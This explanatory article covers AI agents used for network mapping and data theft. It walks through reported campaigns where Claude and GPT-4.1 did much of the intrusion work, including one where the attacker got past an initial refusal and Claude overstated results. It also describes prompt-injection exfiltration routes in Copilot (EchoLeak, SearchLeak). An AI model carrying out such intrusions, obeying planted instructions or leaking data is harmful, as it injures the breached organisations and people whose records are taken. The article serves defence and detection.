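# AI-assisted mapping of internal systems and data theft: how it works and how to detect and prevent it

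## What mapping and data theft with an AI system mean

AI-assisted mapping and data theft is the use of an artificial intelligence system to list an organisation's machines, accounts, databases and files, and to send some of the data to people who have no right to it. Intruders have scanned networks and copied customer tables for decades, by hand or with scripts. Now software built around a language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, can choose which system to query, read the reply and use it to decide the next step. Many organisations have also connected such a model to their own mail, files and records, so an attacker can either bring an AI system or use the victim's. Recovering a model's training data from the model itself is a different problem, because that data comes from the model's maker and not from the systems an organisation has connected to it.

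Access that seems harmless when one employee uses it may not be harmless when software can use it much faster. An invented firm with 2,000 staff illustrates this. It has an assistant, meaning an AI system that an organisation has connected to its own services. The assistant can read mail, shared files and a database of 500,000 customer records, and staff open 10,000 sessions with it a day, an average of five each. An account manager who looked at 50 customer records a day would need 10,000 working days, or about forty years, to see them all. A program that fetched 1,000 records per request, at one request a second, would finish in under nine minutes.

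### From a language model to an agent

On its own, a large language model (LLM) turns text into text and cannot open a file or log in to anything. Programmers make it into an agent by adding software that supplies a goal and a list of tools, which are functions such as a file search, a database query or a web request. The model outputs the name of a tool and the values to pass to it. The software runs the call and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then produces either another call or a final answer. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) summarized this in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

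Governments define the term a little more broadly. In May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced joint guidance on agentic AI with five other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, their definition covers systems of one or more agents that interpret context, make decisions and act, often without continuous human intervention.

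The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting models to tools and data sources, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* compares it to USB-C, a single type of plug that works with many devices. The maintainers' release announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), reported close to half a billion downloads a month of the main software kits by July 2026.

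A Model Context Protocol (MCP) installation has a host, which is the application the user works in, and a set of servers, each of which provides access to a service such as a mail system or a database. The host runs a separate client for each server, enforces the security policy and handles the user's consent. Under MCP's design rules, no server should be able to read the whole conversation or see into another server. This separation protects the servers from one another, but their contents still mix inside the model because the host gathers results from all of them into the text the model reads.

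Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers these functions, describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them without a person picking each one. It adds that there should always be a human able to refuse a call. In technical standards, "should" is a strong recommendation rather than a requirement, and the protocol requires no particular form of user interaction. Whether anyone at the example firm sees a call before it runs therefore depends on the product the firm bought and how the firm set it up.

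An agent needs few tools to map a database and read it. *Stateless MCP has recaptured my interest (and inspired mcp-explorer and datasette-mcp)* (Willison, 2026) describes a small server that Willison published in July 2026. It offers three tools, one that lists the databases, one that shows how a given database is organised, and one that runs a read-only query. Willison connected it to a copy of his own blog and asked Claude, Anthropic's model, what he had written lately about MCP. The model ran seven queries to find out. A stranger exploring a database would take the same three steps in the same order. The two cases differ only in who is asking and what the database contains. Willison nonetheless regards tools of this kind as easier to audit and control than the usual alternative of giving an agent a command line and an internet connection.

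Most useful calls also need a credential, such as a password, key or token, that proves to a system who is asking. MCP's authorisation relies on a person approving access in a browser. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), MCP's two lead maintainers, note in *The New MCP Roadmap* that this is a poor fit for the growing number of agents that run in the cloud for a user who is not present, or that hand narrower authority to sub-agents. They want a standard way to recognise such agents, in place of pasted keys and long-lived tokens, but in August 2026 that was still a plan. A database can check the token that arrives with a query, but even if the token is valid, it cannot check whose words led the model to send the query.

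### What a structured prompt adds

A structured prompt is a reusable instruction that fixes the task, its steps and the form of the answer, so that software can run it many times without a person reading each answer and deciding what to ask next. Suppose the example firm's IT department wants the owner, software version and last update date for each of 400 servers. It writes the instruction once, and a short program runs it for each server. Because every answer has the same fields, the program can store each one as a row in a table, sort the rows and use them to start the next job.

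Ordinary scripts have long compiled tables of servers from sources that share a layout. A language model can fill in the same columns from a wiki page, a mail thread and a configuration file, even though nobody wrote them for that purpose. An intruder's table would hold the same facts about the same servers, and the intruder could use it as a list of machines to access.

MCP specifies formats on the tool's side of the call. A tool's definition formally describes the inputs it accepts and may also describe its outputs. If an MCP server declares an output format, its results must fit that format. When the tool's results and the model's answers both have known formats, a long chain of steps can run unattended. But correctly formatted data can still be wrong. If a model guesses who owns a server, it will put the guess in the right column, and the next program will treat it as fact.

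### The stages of a theft

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour called ATT&CK. It groups attackers' techniques by purpose into fifteen tactics, such as getting into a network or stealing passwords. Four of the tactics cover most of mapping and data theft.

Enumeration, or mapping, is the systematic listing of machines, services, accounts, files or records. The corresponding tactic in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue is Discovery, which MITRE describes as "The adversary is trying to figure out your environment." Its techniques include listing accounts and the groups that hold special permissions, searching folders and shared drives, and finding out which services run on which machines. Discovery takes place after the intruder has got in; ATT&CK has a separate tactic, Reconnaissance, for gathering information to plan an operation.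 Attackers often use the operating system's own utilities for Discovery, so a single listing can look much like routine administrative work.

Lateral movement means moving from one compromised system to others in the same organisation. An attacker can install remote-access software to do this, but MITRE says that using legitimate credentials and built-in tools may be stealthier. Lateral movement also includes using stolen access tokens, which applications use in place of a login.

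Collection means gathering the data the attacker wants. MITRE's list of sources includes mail, shared drives, chat applications and customer-relationship software, which nearly matches what firms now connect to their AI assistants. Exfiltration means transferring data to someone who is not entitled to it. Attackers can send the data through a popular web service, which MITRE says provides cover because machines on the network probably already communicate with the service and the firewall may already allow the traffic. An AI provider, the company that runs a model and sells access to it, can provide the same cover in any office that uses one.

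An assistant can shorten this sequence. The example firm's assistant already has access to the mail system, the file store and the customer database, so whoever directs it doesn't need to break into each one. The assistant can list what is there and collect it in one session, and if the thief is the person at the keyboard, the data is exfiltrated once the answer appears on the screen. A defender who watches only for movement between machines may see none. MITRE's *Lateral Movement* entry in ATLAS, a companion catalogue for attacks on AI systems, lists agents as valuable targets because they commonly have more permissions than standard user accounts.

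### Four routes

Most directly, the attacker runs the agent. The attacker rents a model from a provider or downloads one, connects it to scanning and database tools, and aims it at a target. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign in which a state-sponsored group used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, in this way.

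An attacker can also use prompt injection to redirect the organisation's own assistant without logging in to it. The attacker places text in material the assistant might read, such as an incoming email, a shared document or a web page. When an employee's request leads the assistant to read that text, the model treats it as an instruction. EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers disclosed in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, allowed this kind of attack.

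Someone with a valid or stolen login doesn't need to trick the assistant. A departing salesman, or a stranger with his password, can ask it for the customer list. The assistant is working as designed, and the fault is in how logins are managed or how much data the account can access.

Finally, malicious software can call an AI tool already on the victim's machine, such as the coding agent on a programmer's laptop. The malware's author then does not have to write code that recognises valuable files, because the tool can search for them, using the victim's subscription and whatever access the victim has given it.

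Different parties can observe each of these.

| Route | What the organisation can observe | What the model's provider can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker runs the agent | Scans, logins and queries on its own systems, but none of the attacker's instructions | Instructions and tool results, if the provider hosts the model; nothing, if the attacker runs a downloaded one |
| Planted text redirects the assistant | The session, the text the assistant read and each tool call, if the firm logs them | The same text and calls, under the organisation's own account |
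| Someone with a login asks | A login and a session in an employee's name | Ordinary-looking questions from a customer |
| Malicious software calls a local AI tool | A program starting on the machine, and traffic to the provider | Requests under the victim's account |

An organisation that hosts its own model has no outside provider to watch the second and third routes. Where there is a provider, it and the organisation see different parts of the evidence. In the 2025 campaign, Anthropic could see only how the group used Claude, and the attackers had divided the work into tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation. The victims could see the traffic on their own networks but not the instructions behind it. When an attacker uses a stolen login, the organisation is much better placed than the provider to detect it, because only the organisation knows whether someone in accounts has any reason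 to want 5,000 customer addresses. An employee whose assistant has read a planted email may be the worst placed of all, because the answer on the screen looks normal.

### The confused deputy

In computer science, a "confused deputy" is a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had given its compiler, the program that translates source code into a runnable form, permission to write in the compiler's home directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the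 operating system allowed the write and the billing information was lost.

Hardy concluded that the compiler got its authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the permission attached to it, and could not specify which one to use for a given file. Checking file names would not have helped, because some users had good reason to write to that directory and the billing file was not the only sensitive one there. The engineers added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon turned out to need more than two.

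An assistant can end up in the compiler's position. If the example firm runs its assistant under a single account that can read all 500,000 customer records, a warehouse worker whose own login opens none of them can ask the assistant for one, and the database will allow the request because the assistant's account has access. Planted text goes beyond Hardy's case, because the user who named the billing file had at least run the compiler, while a stranger who plants text in an email has no authority to instruct the assistant. The model receives the employee's request and the stranger's email as one run of text, with no reliable marker of which one may give it orders.

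An attacker's own agent is not a confused deputy, because it works for the person who runs it. Neither is an assistant that gives a thief only what the stolen login would have opened anyway; in that case, the problem to fix is the stolen login. The Model Context Protocol's *security best practices* use the term more narrowly, for servers that pass requests on to another company's service and that a malicious client can exploit to obtain authorisation without the user's proper consent. TechInformed reported that the six agencies' 2026 guidance also includes a confused-deputy scenario and warns that an agent with excessive privileges can amplify a single compromise.

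Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file could not give the compiler a capability for it. At the example firm, the assistant would receive, with each request, access to the customer record the request concerns, and would have no standing right to the other 499,999. Planted text could still misdirect the assistant, but the assistant could reach only that one record.

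## What attackers' AI agents have done in real intrusions

Between September 2025 and August 2026, attackers ran AI agents against companies, political parties and government agencies in several countries. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, whose model Claude did much of the agents' work. Further evidence comes from logs that one attacker left where a security firm could read them.

### GTG-1002

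Anthropic calls the group behind the 2025 Claude Code campaign GTG-1002 and assesses that the group works for the Chinese state. In mid-September 2025 it detected the group attacking about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. It spent ten days tracing the operation and banned accounts as it found them.

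The group's members chose the targets. Their software then started several copies of Claude Code, gave each a narrow task such as scanning a network or checking a credential, and connected them to ordinary open-source security tools through MCP servers. It also recorded progress, so a campaign could stop and resume days later. People stepped back in at fixed points to approve the move from mapping to attack, the use of stolen credentials for lateral movement, and the final choice of data to take and keep.

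Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work on its own and that humans contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort. In one worked example, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. In another, Claude spent two to six hours inside a database and a person spent five to twenty minutes. People account for only about 3 to 5% of the time in both examples. Setting up the campaigns took further human effort, which may explain why their overall share is higher.

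The estimate rests on the pace, volume and pattern of requests. At its peak the operation sent thousands of requests, several per second, which is faster than anyone can type. Software must therefore have sent them, but an ordinary script can work that fast too, so the pace doesn't prove that the model chose the steps.

In one successful intrusion, Claude listed the victim's internal services, mapped the network across several address ranges, and identified databases and workflow systems as valuable. Against other targets it catalogued hundreds of services. It then tried stolen credentials on internal systems and mapped which systems each login opened.

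At one technology company, Claude logged in to a database with a stolen credential and examined how it was organised. It extracted account details and password hashes (scrambled forms of passwords), created an account the group could use to return, and sorted the results by intelligence value. Throughout the campaign, it kept files of the services, credentials and data it had found. Anthropic saw signs that the group later handed its access to other teams, which would not have needed to map the network again if they had these files.

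Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, or presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. The group therefore had to check every result, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### The Mexican government breaches

From late December 2025 to mid-February 2026, an unidentified attacker used two commercial AI services to break into federal, state and city bodies in Mexico. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, found the attacker's conversations with Claude in publicly accessible material while testing new ways to observe hackers online. Gambit announced its findings in February and published the full technical report, *The AI-Assisted Breach of Mexico's Government Infrastructure*, on 10 April, after giving the affected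 bodies more time to respond.

VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* repeats Gambit's main figures. Gambit recovered 1,088 prompts to Claude Code, which led to 5,317 commands in 34 sessions on the victims' systems, or just under five commands per prompt. By Gambit's count, Claude Code generated and executed about 75% of the attacker's remote commands. The attacker used a 17,550-line program to send data from 305 internal servers to a second model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, for analysis. The program collected 2,597 structured reports.

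Other outlets give the same numbers, but they all took them from Gambit, so their agreement shows only that they copied the figures correctly.

All 305 servers belonged to SAT, the federal tax authority, according to SOCRadar's *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026). The program collected each server's running processes, open network ports, configuration files, credentials and login keys. At an hour per server, one person would need about 38 eight-hour days to read that material, and their notes would be hard to compare because the servers were configured differently. GPT-4.1 turned the material into reports with a common structure, so the operator could compare the servers and see where a password found on one might work on another.

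Curtis Simpson, Gambit's chief strategy officer, told reporters that the reports included plans specifying "exactly which internal targets to attack next and what credentials to use". The attacker also fed the reports back to Claude, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*, so the other model's map of the network guided the commands that Claude ran. When the operator didn't recognise a system, the AI explained it. One person could therefore work through an unfamiliar network at a pace that would normally require a team with several specialists.

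Claude at first refused to help. About 40 minutes after that refusal, the attacker was running code on a live government server.

According to SOCRadar, the largest sets of data that Gambit believes the attacker took are 195 million taxpayer records from the tax authority and about 220 million records from Mexico City's civil registry. Smaller sets, such as 17,000 records of domestic violence victims held by the state of Jalisco, may do more harm to the people in them. The attacker also built a service that queried the tax authority's live databases, and used it to forge tax certificates that contained current, genuine data.

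Some of the supposed victims deny being breached. The national electoral institute told reporters that it had found no unauthorised access in recent months, and Jalisco's government said that the breach had affected only federal networks. SC Media reported that the tax authority had also dismissed the claim. Mexico Business News' *SAT Denies Claims of Data Breach* (2025) covers a separate denial by the tax authority, dated 30 December, before Gambit had published anything. It concerns 120,000 digital tax receipts offered for sale, allegedly from the authority's mobile invoice application. OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, notes the authorities' denial but still classes the breach as harm that occurred, based on Gambit's findings and expert analysis.

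Counts of the victims and attackers also vary. *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* (Paganini, 2026) listed ten agencies and a financial institution on 1 March, while Gambit's April report lists nine government organisations. The April report describes a single operator, although Gambit had earlier described a small group, probably fewer than five people. For the electoral institute, Gambit counts 13,800 voter card records as taken and estimates that tens of millions more were within reach, two figures that are easy to conflate in headlines.

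The 195 million taxpayer records cannot represent 195 million living people either, because Mexico's population is only about 130 million. Companies, dead taxpayers and duplicates may account for the difference. Gambit reported in February that the stolen data totaled 150 gigabytes. That allows an average of at most about 770 bytes per taxpayer record, which is enough for a database row with a name, an address and some tax details, but far too little for scanned documents.

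Even with these gaps, outsiders can check more of this case than of any other here. Gambit had the attacker's prompts and commands, which rarely survive. Dragos, a firm that secures industrial control systems, examined more than 350 of the recovered files, mostly scripts written by the AI, although at Gambit's request. Anthropic and OpenAI both banned accounts linked to the attacker. However, Gambit had a commercial reason to want attention, since it announced $61 million in funding on the day it released its first findings.

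### GTG-50014 and GTG-50029

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its cases involve criminals, a lone activist and suspected state groups.

The label GTG-50014 covers several clusters of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it. One affiliate broke into a company that hosts software for other businesses and extracted data belonging to about 200 of the company's customers. The affiliate then copied a store of login sessions. In about 34 hours, it obtained more than 2,100 sets of Microsoft login tokens from over 40 corporate tenants (each tenant is one company's own area in a shared cloud service). Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all of the work.

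Tokens work in place of a login, so in principle the attackers could use the stolen ones to get into more than 40 companies without breaking into each one separately.

Attackers moved even faster in other intrusions in the same group. In one, they went from a single stolen developer token to full administrative control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. They took more than a terabyte from a technology provider, including hundreds of thousands of national identifiers and millions of payment card records. According to Anthropic, the attackers often gave the AI a general goal, such as finding valuable data that a given credential could access, and may not have understood the victim's systems themselves.

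GTG-50029, a lone French-speaking activist, attacked European political parties, media, think tanks and their software suppliers in the spring of 2026. The activist tracked 42 targets and gained internal access to at least 14. One was a platform for managing political campaigns that had an exposed search function. The activist used agents to query that function repeatedly and took about 140,000 records, some including people's political opinions.

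Across the campaign, the activist took an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of database copies, with details of party donors and members, and a mailbox of 15,000 messages. With Claude's help, the activist also built a search engine, loaded it with tens of millions of rows from these intrusions and other breaches, and published it on the dark web, where visitors could search by name for people affiliated with the targeted political movement. Most people would struggle to find one person in the database copies without such a tool. As in Mexico, the AI helped both to steal the data and to make it usable.

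### The four cases compared

| Case | Speed | Breadth | What people decided | Data taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | 1–4 hours to find and exploit a flaw; 2–6 hours to work through a database | About 30 targets; a handful of confirmed intrusions | Targets, the start of each attack, use of stolen credentials, data to keep | Account details, password hashes, configurations and proprietary data; no total volume |
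| Mexican government | About 40 minutes from first refusal to code on a live server; about seven weeks in all | Nine organisations; reports on 305 tax authority servers | Direction of the work through 1,088 prompts | By Gambit's count, 195 million taxpayer and about 220 million civil records |
| GTG-50014 | About 34 hours for the token theft; about 3 hours from one token to full control in another case | More than 40 tenants in the token theft; about 200 customers of one supplier | General goals, extortion demands | More than 2,100 token sets; over a terabyte from one technology provider |
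| GTG-50029 | No comparable times | 42 targets; at least 14 entered | Targets, what to publish | About 140,000 records through one search function; 12–26 GB of database copies |

The times are hard to compare because they cover different things. For GTG-1002, they cover Claude's work on one task at one victim, while the 34 hours for GTG-50014 cover a theft that reached dozens of companies through one supplier. The data columns are also hard to compare, since 2,100 working tokens may be worth more to a thief than a million old addresses.

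The clearest difference between 2025 and 2026 is that people became less involved in the middle of an operation. In 2025, GTG-1002's members approved each escalation. Anthropic places GTG-50014 and GTG-50029 among the 2026 operations in which groups of agents explored, broke in and stole from several victims in parallel, for hours or days, with minimal human input. People still made most of the decisions at the start and end, when they picked targets, reviewed results and decided how to profit.

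Attacks in which AI acted more autonomously did not always do more harm. In several of the most serious compromises Anthropic found, a person directed every step. GTG-20006, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, used Claude to run commands on victims' networks while a human made each targeting decision. The group stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. An organisation that looks only for fully autonomous attackers would miss such a group.

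### How far the AI did the work

Anthropic's 80 to 90% figure drew criticism as soon as it appeared in November 2025. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* collected complaints that the company had given defenders no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses, domain names and file fingerprints that an organisation can search for in its own logs. A security specialist who writes as djnn objected that the account did not name the tools and that readers could verify very little of it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence.

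Others doubted that the attack was as autonomous as claimed. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the researcher Daniel Card, who called the affair "a marketing stunt". It also quotes Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, who did not believe that attackers could get models to do what nobody else could. Independent researchers cited in *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* said that agents could not yet carry out multi-step tasks without human input. They also thought that agents automated attacks little better than decades-old hacking tools.

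The complaint about evidence still holds for GTG-1002. MITRE ATT&CK's entry for the campaign now lists dozens of separate actions, six of them Discovery techniques, but it relies on Anthropic's account and so isn't independent confirmation. The complaint about capability is now much weaker, because Gambit's logs contain thousands of commands that an agent ran on live government systems, about five per human prompt. Anthropic's 2026 cases also include scheduled jobs that renewed stolen tokens and collected victims' cloud files without human involvement.

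The September 2026 publication also partly resolves the first complaint. It lists network addresses, domains, malware names and the places where attackers sent data, so possible victims can check their own records. Microsoft's own account, published in July 2026, of how the Russian group attacked guests through hotel wifi also supports that case. For GTG-50014 and GTG-50029, though, Anthropic is still the only source for how much of the work the AI did. An address in a victim's log can confirm that an attacker was there, but not whether a person or a model chose the next command, because that evidence is in the prompts.

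Neither provider saw the whole of the Mexican case. Even the full record of Claude's commands would have told Anthropic little about the 2,597 reports, because the attacker produced them with an OpenAI model. OpenAI, in turn, could not see the commands Claude issued. According to Claims Journal, OpenAI told reporters in February that its tools had not complied with the hacker's attempts to break its rules. But according to Gambit's April figures, the attacker used an OpenAI model to analyze all 305 servers. Both accounts could be accurate if the analysis requests looked like ordinary systems administration and OpenAI did not count them as violations.

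Providers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its 2026 cases are the most notable and novel it found and are not typical misuse. These cases show what attackers can do with an agent, but they can't be used to estimate how many attackers try or fail.

Investigators outside the AI providers have found less impressive intrusions. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, examined an April 2026 intrusion at a Mexican transport organisation and connected it to the earlier government breaches. The attackers repeatedly failed to copy the files they wanted and used a series of numbered scripts, each correcting the last. In a Brazilian campaign, attackers tried to install nine versions of one tool within two hours. Unit 42 inferred from these patterns, and from a chat interface on one attack server, that the attackers used language models. The inference is reasonable, but attackers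 who don't use AI also number their scripts and make mistakes in them.

Even the well-supported percentages measure different things. Gambit's 75% is a share of remote commands, while Anthropic's 80 to 90% is a share of tactical work, and Anthropic published no formula for calculating it. A person who picks the target and approves the theft may make the most important decisions while accounting for a tiny part of either total.

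### Whether AI changed the cost or the technique

Anthropic argues that the attacks use familiar methods, such as stolen credentials, unpatched devices, exposed services and phishing, but that AI has changed their economics. Software that runs many tasks at once now does work that once required a team, and cheaper attacks make smaller victims worth targeting. A criminal crew might once have passed over the example firm because its network would take weeks to learn. If an agent can learn the network in an afternoon, the firm's customer records become a more attractive target.

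Dragos reached a similar view from the Mexican files. *AI in the Breach* says that anyone could look up most of the techniques, and that Claude's contribution was to put them into practice quickly. Claude wrote a 49-module toolkit from publicly available methods and repaired it as parts failed. Another program, which the attacker used to control compromised machines, went from a basic version to a finished one in two days. Gambit found 20 exploits for 20 flaws already listed in public catalogues, and Claude once revised an attack script eight times in seven minutes.

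This evidence supports the claim that AI reduces the work an attack takes, but nobody has measured by how much. There is no comparable attack by the same people without AI, so statements that weeks of work shrank to hours are expert judgements. The 5,317 commands, spread over about seven weeks, come to a little over 100 a day, which one determined person could type. AI probably saved more time by working out what to type on an unfamiliar system and interpreting the output, though some of that time then went into checking false claims and repairing scripts that failed.

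Some attackers have used AI to find or exploit previously unknown flaws. GTG-50029, an activist, worked with Claude to develop an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, a widely used program for running websites, and used it to get into at least four websites. GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking espionage group, ran agents around the clock to search for unknown flaws in network equipment, and one of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible finds in a month. The group also confirmed several unknown flaws in a major security product in its own laboratory.

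Anthropic says that no operation depended on an entirely novel technique. In a narrow sense, these finds are consistent with that, because searching software for flaws is an old practice. But this offers defenders limited comfort, since an organisation can patch a publicly catalogued flaw but not one that only the attacker knows about. If AI makes such unknown flaws easier to find, ordinary attackers will be able to do more.

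Something similar may be happening to detection. GTG-20006 used agents to check whether security products recognised its malware and to rebuild any program the products flagged. Attackers have always replaced tools that defenders learned to spot, but this used to take enough time and money to give defenders some relief. Anthropic says that capable groups can now, at least in theory, replace their tools faster than defenders can write new detections.

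Known defences can still stop attacks that use known methods, and the water utility in Monterrey is the best example. The attacker got into its office network in January 2026 and told Claude to explore. Within hours, Claude had found a server that linked the office network to the systems monitoring and controlling the water supply. Dragos saw no sign that the attacker had been looking for such a system or knew much about industrial systems. Claude identified the server as a valuable target and made a large automated attempt to guess its password. The attempt failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems. The attacker also had difficulty spreading through the rest of the network, which SOCRadar attributes to better patching and maintenance, tighter handling of credentials and a setting that made Windows machines verify the messages they exchanged. The attacker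 still stole about 3,500 procurement records and 5,000 records of suppliers' bids.

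## How an organisation's own AI assistant comes to leak data

The attackers in those cases ran their own AI agents, but an organisation's assistant can also leak data, sometimes to an outsider who has never logged in to any of its systems. Researchers have demonstrated many such leaks and reported them to vendors before anyone is known to have exploited them. Confirmed thefts are rarer, and in the best documented ones the attackers took credentials rather than documents.

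### Three conditions for a leak

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three features that together let an outsider steal data through an AI system: it can read private data, it takes in text that an attacker could have written, and it can send information out.

Suppose an account manager at the example firm asks the assistant to summarise the week's mail, which includes a stranger's email with planted instructions. The assistant follows the instructions, looks up customer records and puts them into something that will reach the stranger's server.

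An assistant that has no permission to send email can still send data out if it can open a web page, display a picture from the web or offer a link to click. When a program requests a page or picture, it sends an address to the server that holds it, and that address can contain other data.

The theft fails if any one of the three conditions is missing. If the assistant reads the stranger's email but cannot open customer records, it has no records to send. If it can open the records but reads only mail from colleagues, the stranger's instructions never reach the model. If it does both but cannot contact anything outside the firm, the instructions may distort the summary, but the assistant cannot send the records out.

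Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent that works unsupervised should have at most two of the three properties within one session. Meta defines the third more broadly than Willison does, to include changing things as well as sending data, because planted text can also make an agent delete a file or place an order. If an agent needs all three, a person should approve its actions, or there should be some other reliable check. Meta concedes that people may approve a warning without reading it. It also says an agent can safely change which properties it has partway through a session, for example by browsing the web first and then losing its outside connection before it opens internal systems.

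Following the rule makes an office assistant less useful, since its value lies largely in reading mail, looking things up and replying. Willison thinks the route by which data can leave is usually the easiest of the three to remove. His running collection of cases, *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, includes OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which limits the network requests that could carry data to an attacker. It reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026. OpenAI says that planted instructions can still reach the model and affect its answers, and that most users don't need the setting.

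Models have also become harder to mislead. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test planted instructions on Claude Code in a mode where software, rather than the user, decides whether an action is safe. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in July 2026. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. But they covered only 72 scenarios, so they were probably not independent, and a determined attacker would write new scenarios. Willison has asked for more independent confirmation. The test also covered a programming agent, so it is weak evidence about an office assistant that reads strangers' mail.

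### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. Aim Labs, then Aim Security's research department, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. All three conditions were present, and Microsoft had placed defences at several points between the attacker and the data.

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' account of a vulnerability in Copilot. Before answering a question, Copilot retrieves relevant material from the user's mailbox, stored files, internal sites and Teams chats. Only employees can use Copilot, but anyone can email an employee, and Copilot could retrieve that email together with internal documents. The employee only had to ask Copilot a later question for which it retrieved the email, and did not have to open the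 email or click anything.

The first boundary was a classifier, a program meant to recognise planted instructions and block them before they reach the model. It let the researchers' email through. Ravia says such classifiers are hard to train because real examples are scarce and the instructions can concern any topic, in any tone or language.

Once the email was in the model's input, nothing separated it from the internal material. Copilot could read whatever the employee could, and the attack could take anything Copilot had loaded for the conversation, including earlier messages and retrieved files. The attacker did not need to know which documents existed, because the model could pick out the sensitive ones.

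Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", which is close to Hardy's confused deputy. In a post on *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, Willison doubts that the pattern is new or needs its own name, because models have never been able to take account of where text came from.

Two more boundaries were supposed to keep the data in. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but this filter missed some. The user's browser loaded pictures only from a list of approved sites, but an approved site could be made to fetch from sites that were not on the list. The data could therefore leave as soon as the answer appeared on the screen. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, note that the only unusual thing the victim saw might have been a broken image.

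Several imperfect defences in a row can stop most attacks. If each of four defences independently blocked 90% of attempts, only one attempt in 10,000 would get past them all. But an attacker who can study the product can work out how to get past each defence separately, as the researchers did, and then combine the methods, so the one-in-10,000 estimate no longer applies.

Microsoft began repairs in the spring and deployed a full fix on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after the report. Customers did not have to do anything, and according to Ravia they could not have protected themselves earlier, because no administrator setting would have prevented the attack. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft now strips some links and embedded images from content that arrives from outside. Microsoft reportedly also added options to stop Copilot from using outside communications in certain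 contexts.

EchoLeak has been demonstrated, but no theft using it is known. Microsoft told the discoverers that the flaw had affected no customers. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, shows that three days after the disclosure in June, CISA also recorded no exploitation. Outsiders have to rely largely on Microsoft's answer, because Microsoft runs the service and can look for traces across all its customers, which a single customer cannot do.

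Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. The attack targeted a real product but took place only in the researchers' tests. Willison had already collected similar leaks in more than a dozen products, going back to April 2023. Ravia's claim to be first is narrower and easier to defend, because earlier demonstrations either needed the user to direct the chatbot to a malicious page or tightly restricted what data could leak.

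The official severity scores for EchoLeak also differ. Microsoft gives it 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology gives it 7.5, both in the same GCVE record. Most of the gap comes from a disagreement over whether the damage counts as spreading beyond the component that contained the flaw.

### SearchLeak and other demonstrated leaks

A year later, researchers at the data security firm Varonis found a comparable leak in Copilot's enterprise search, though this one needed a click (*SearchLeak*, 2026). The attacker sent an employee a link to a genuine Microsoft address, and when the employee clicked it, Copilot treated the search text in the link as an instruction. An organisation that had stopped Copilot reading outside email would still have been exposed, because the attacker's text arrived in the link.

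Copilot then searched with the employee's permissions, so it could reach mail, calendar entries and files on the company's internal sites. Varonis demonstrated the theft of an email's subject line, where many companies put one-time security codes. Varonis also lists other possible losses, including salary details and acquisition plans, based on what Copilot could read rather than what the researchers extracted.

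The controls on Copilot's output failed again, including the list of approved sites. Microsoft had closed the EchoLeak route that Aim Labs found, but the list still contained a site for a different Microsoft service that would contact outside servers on request.

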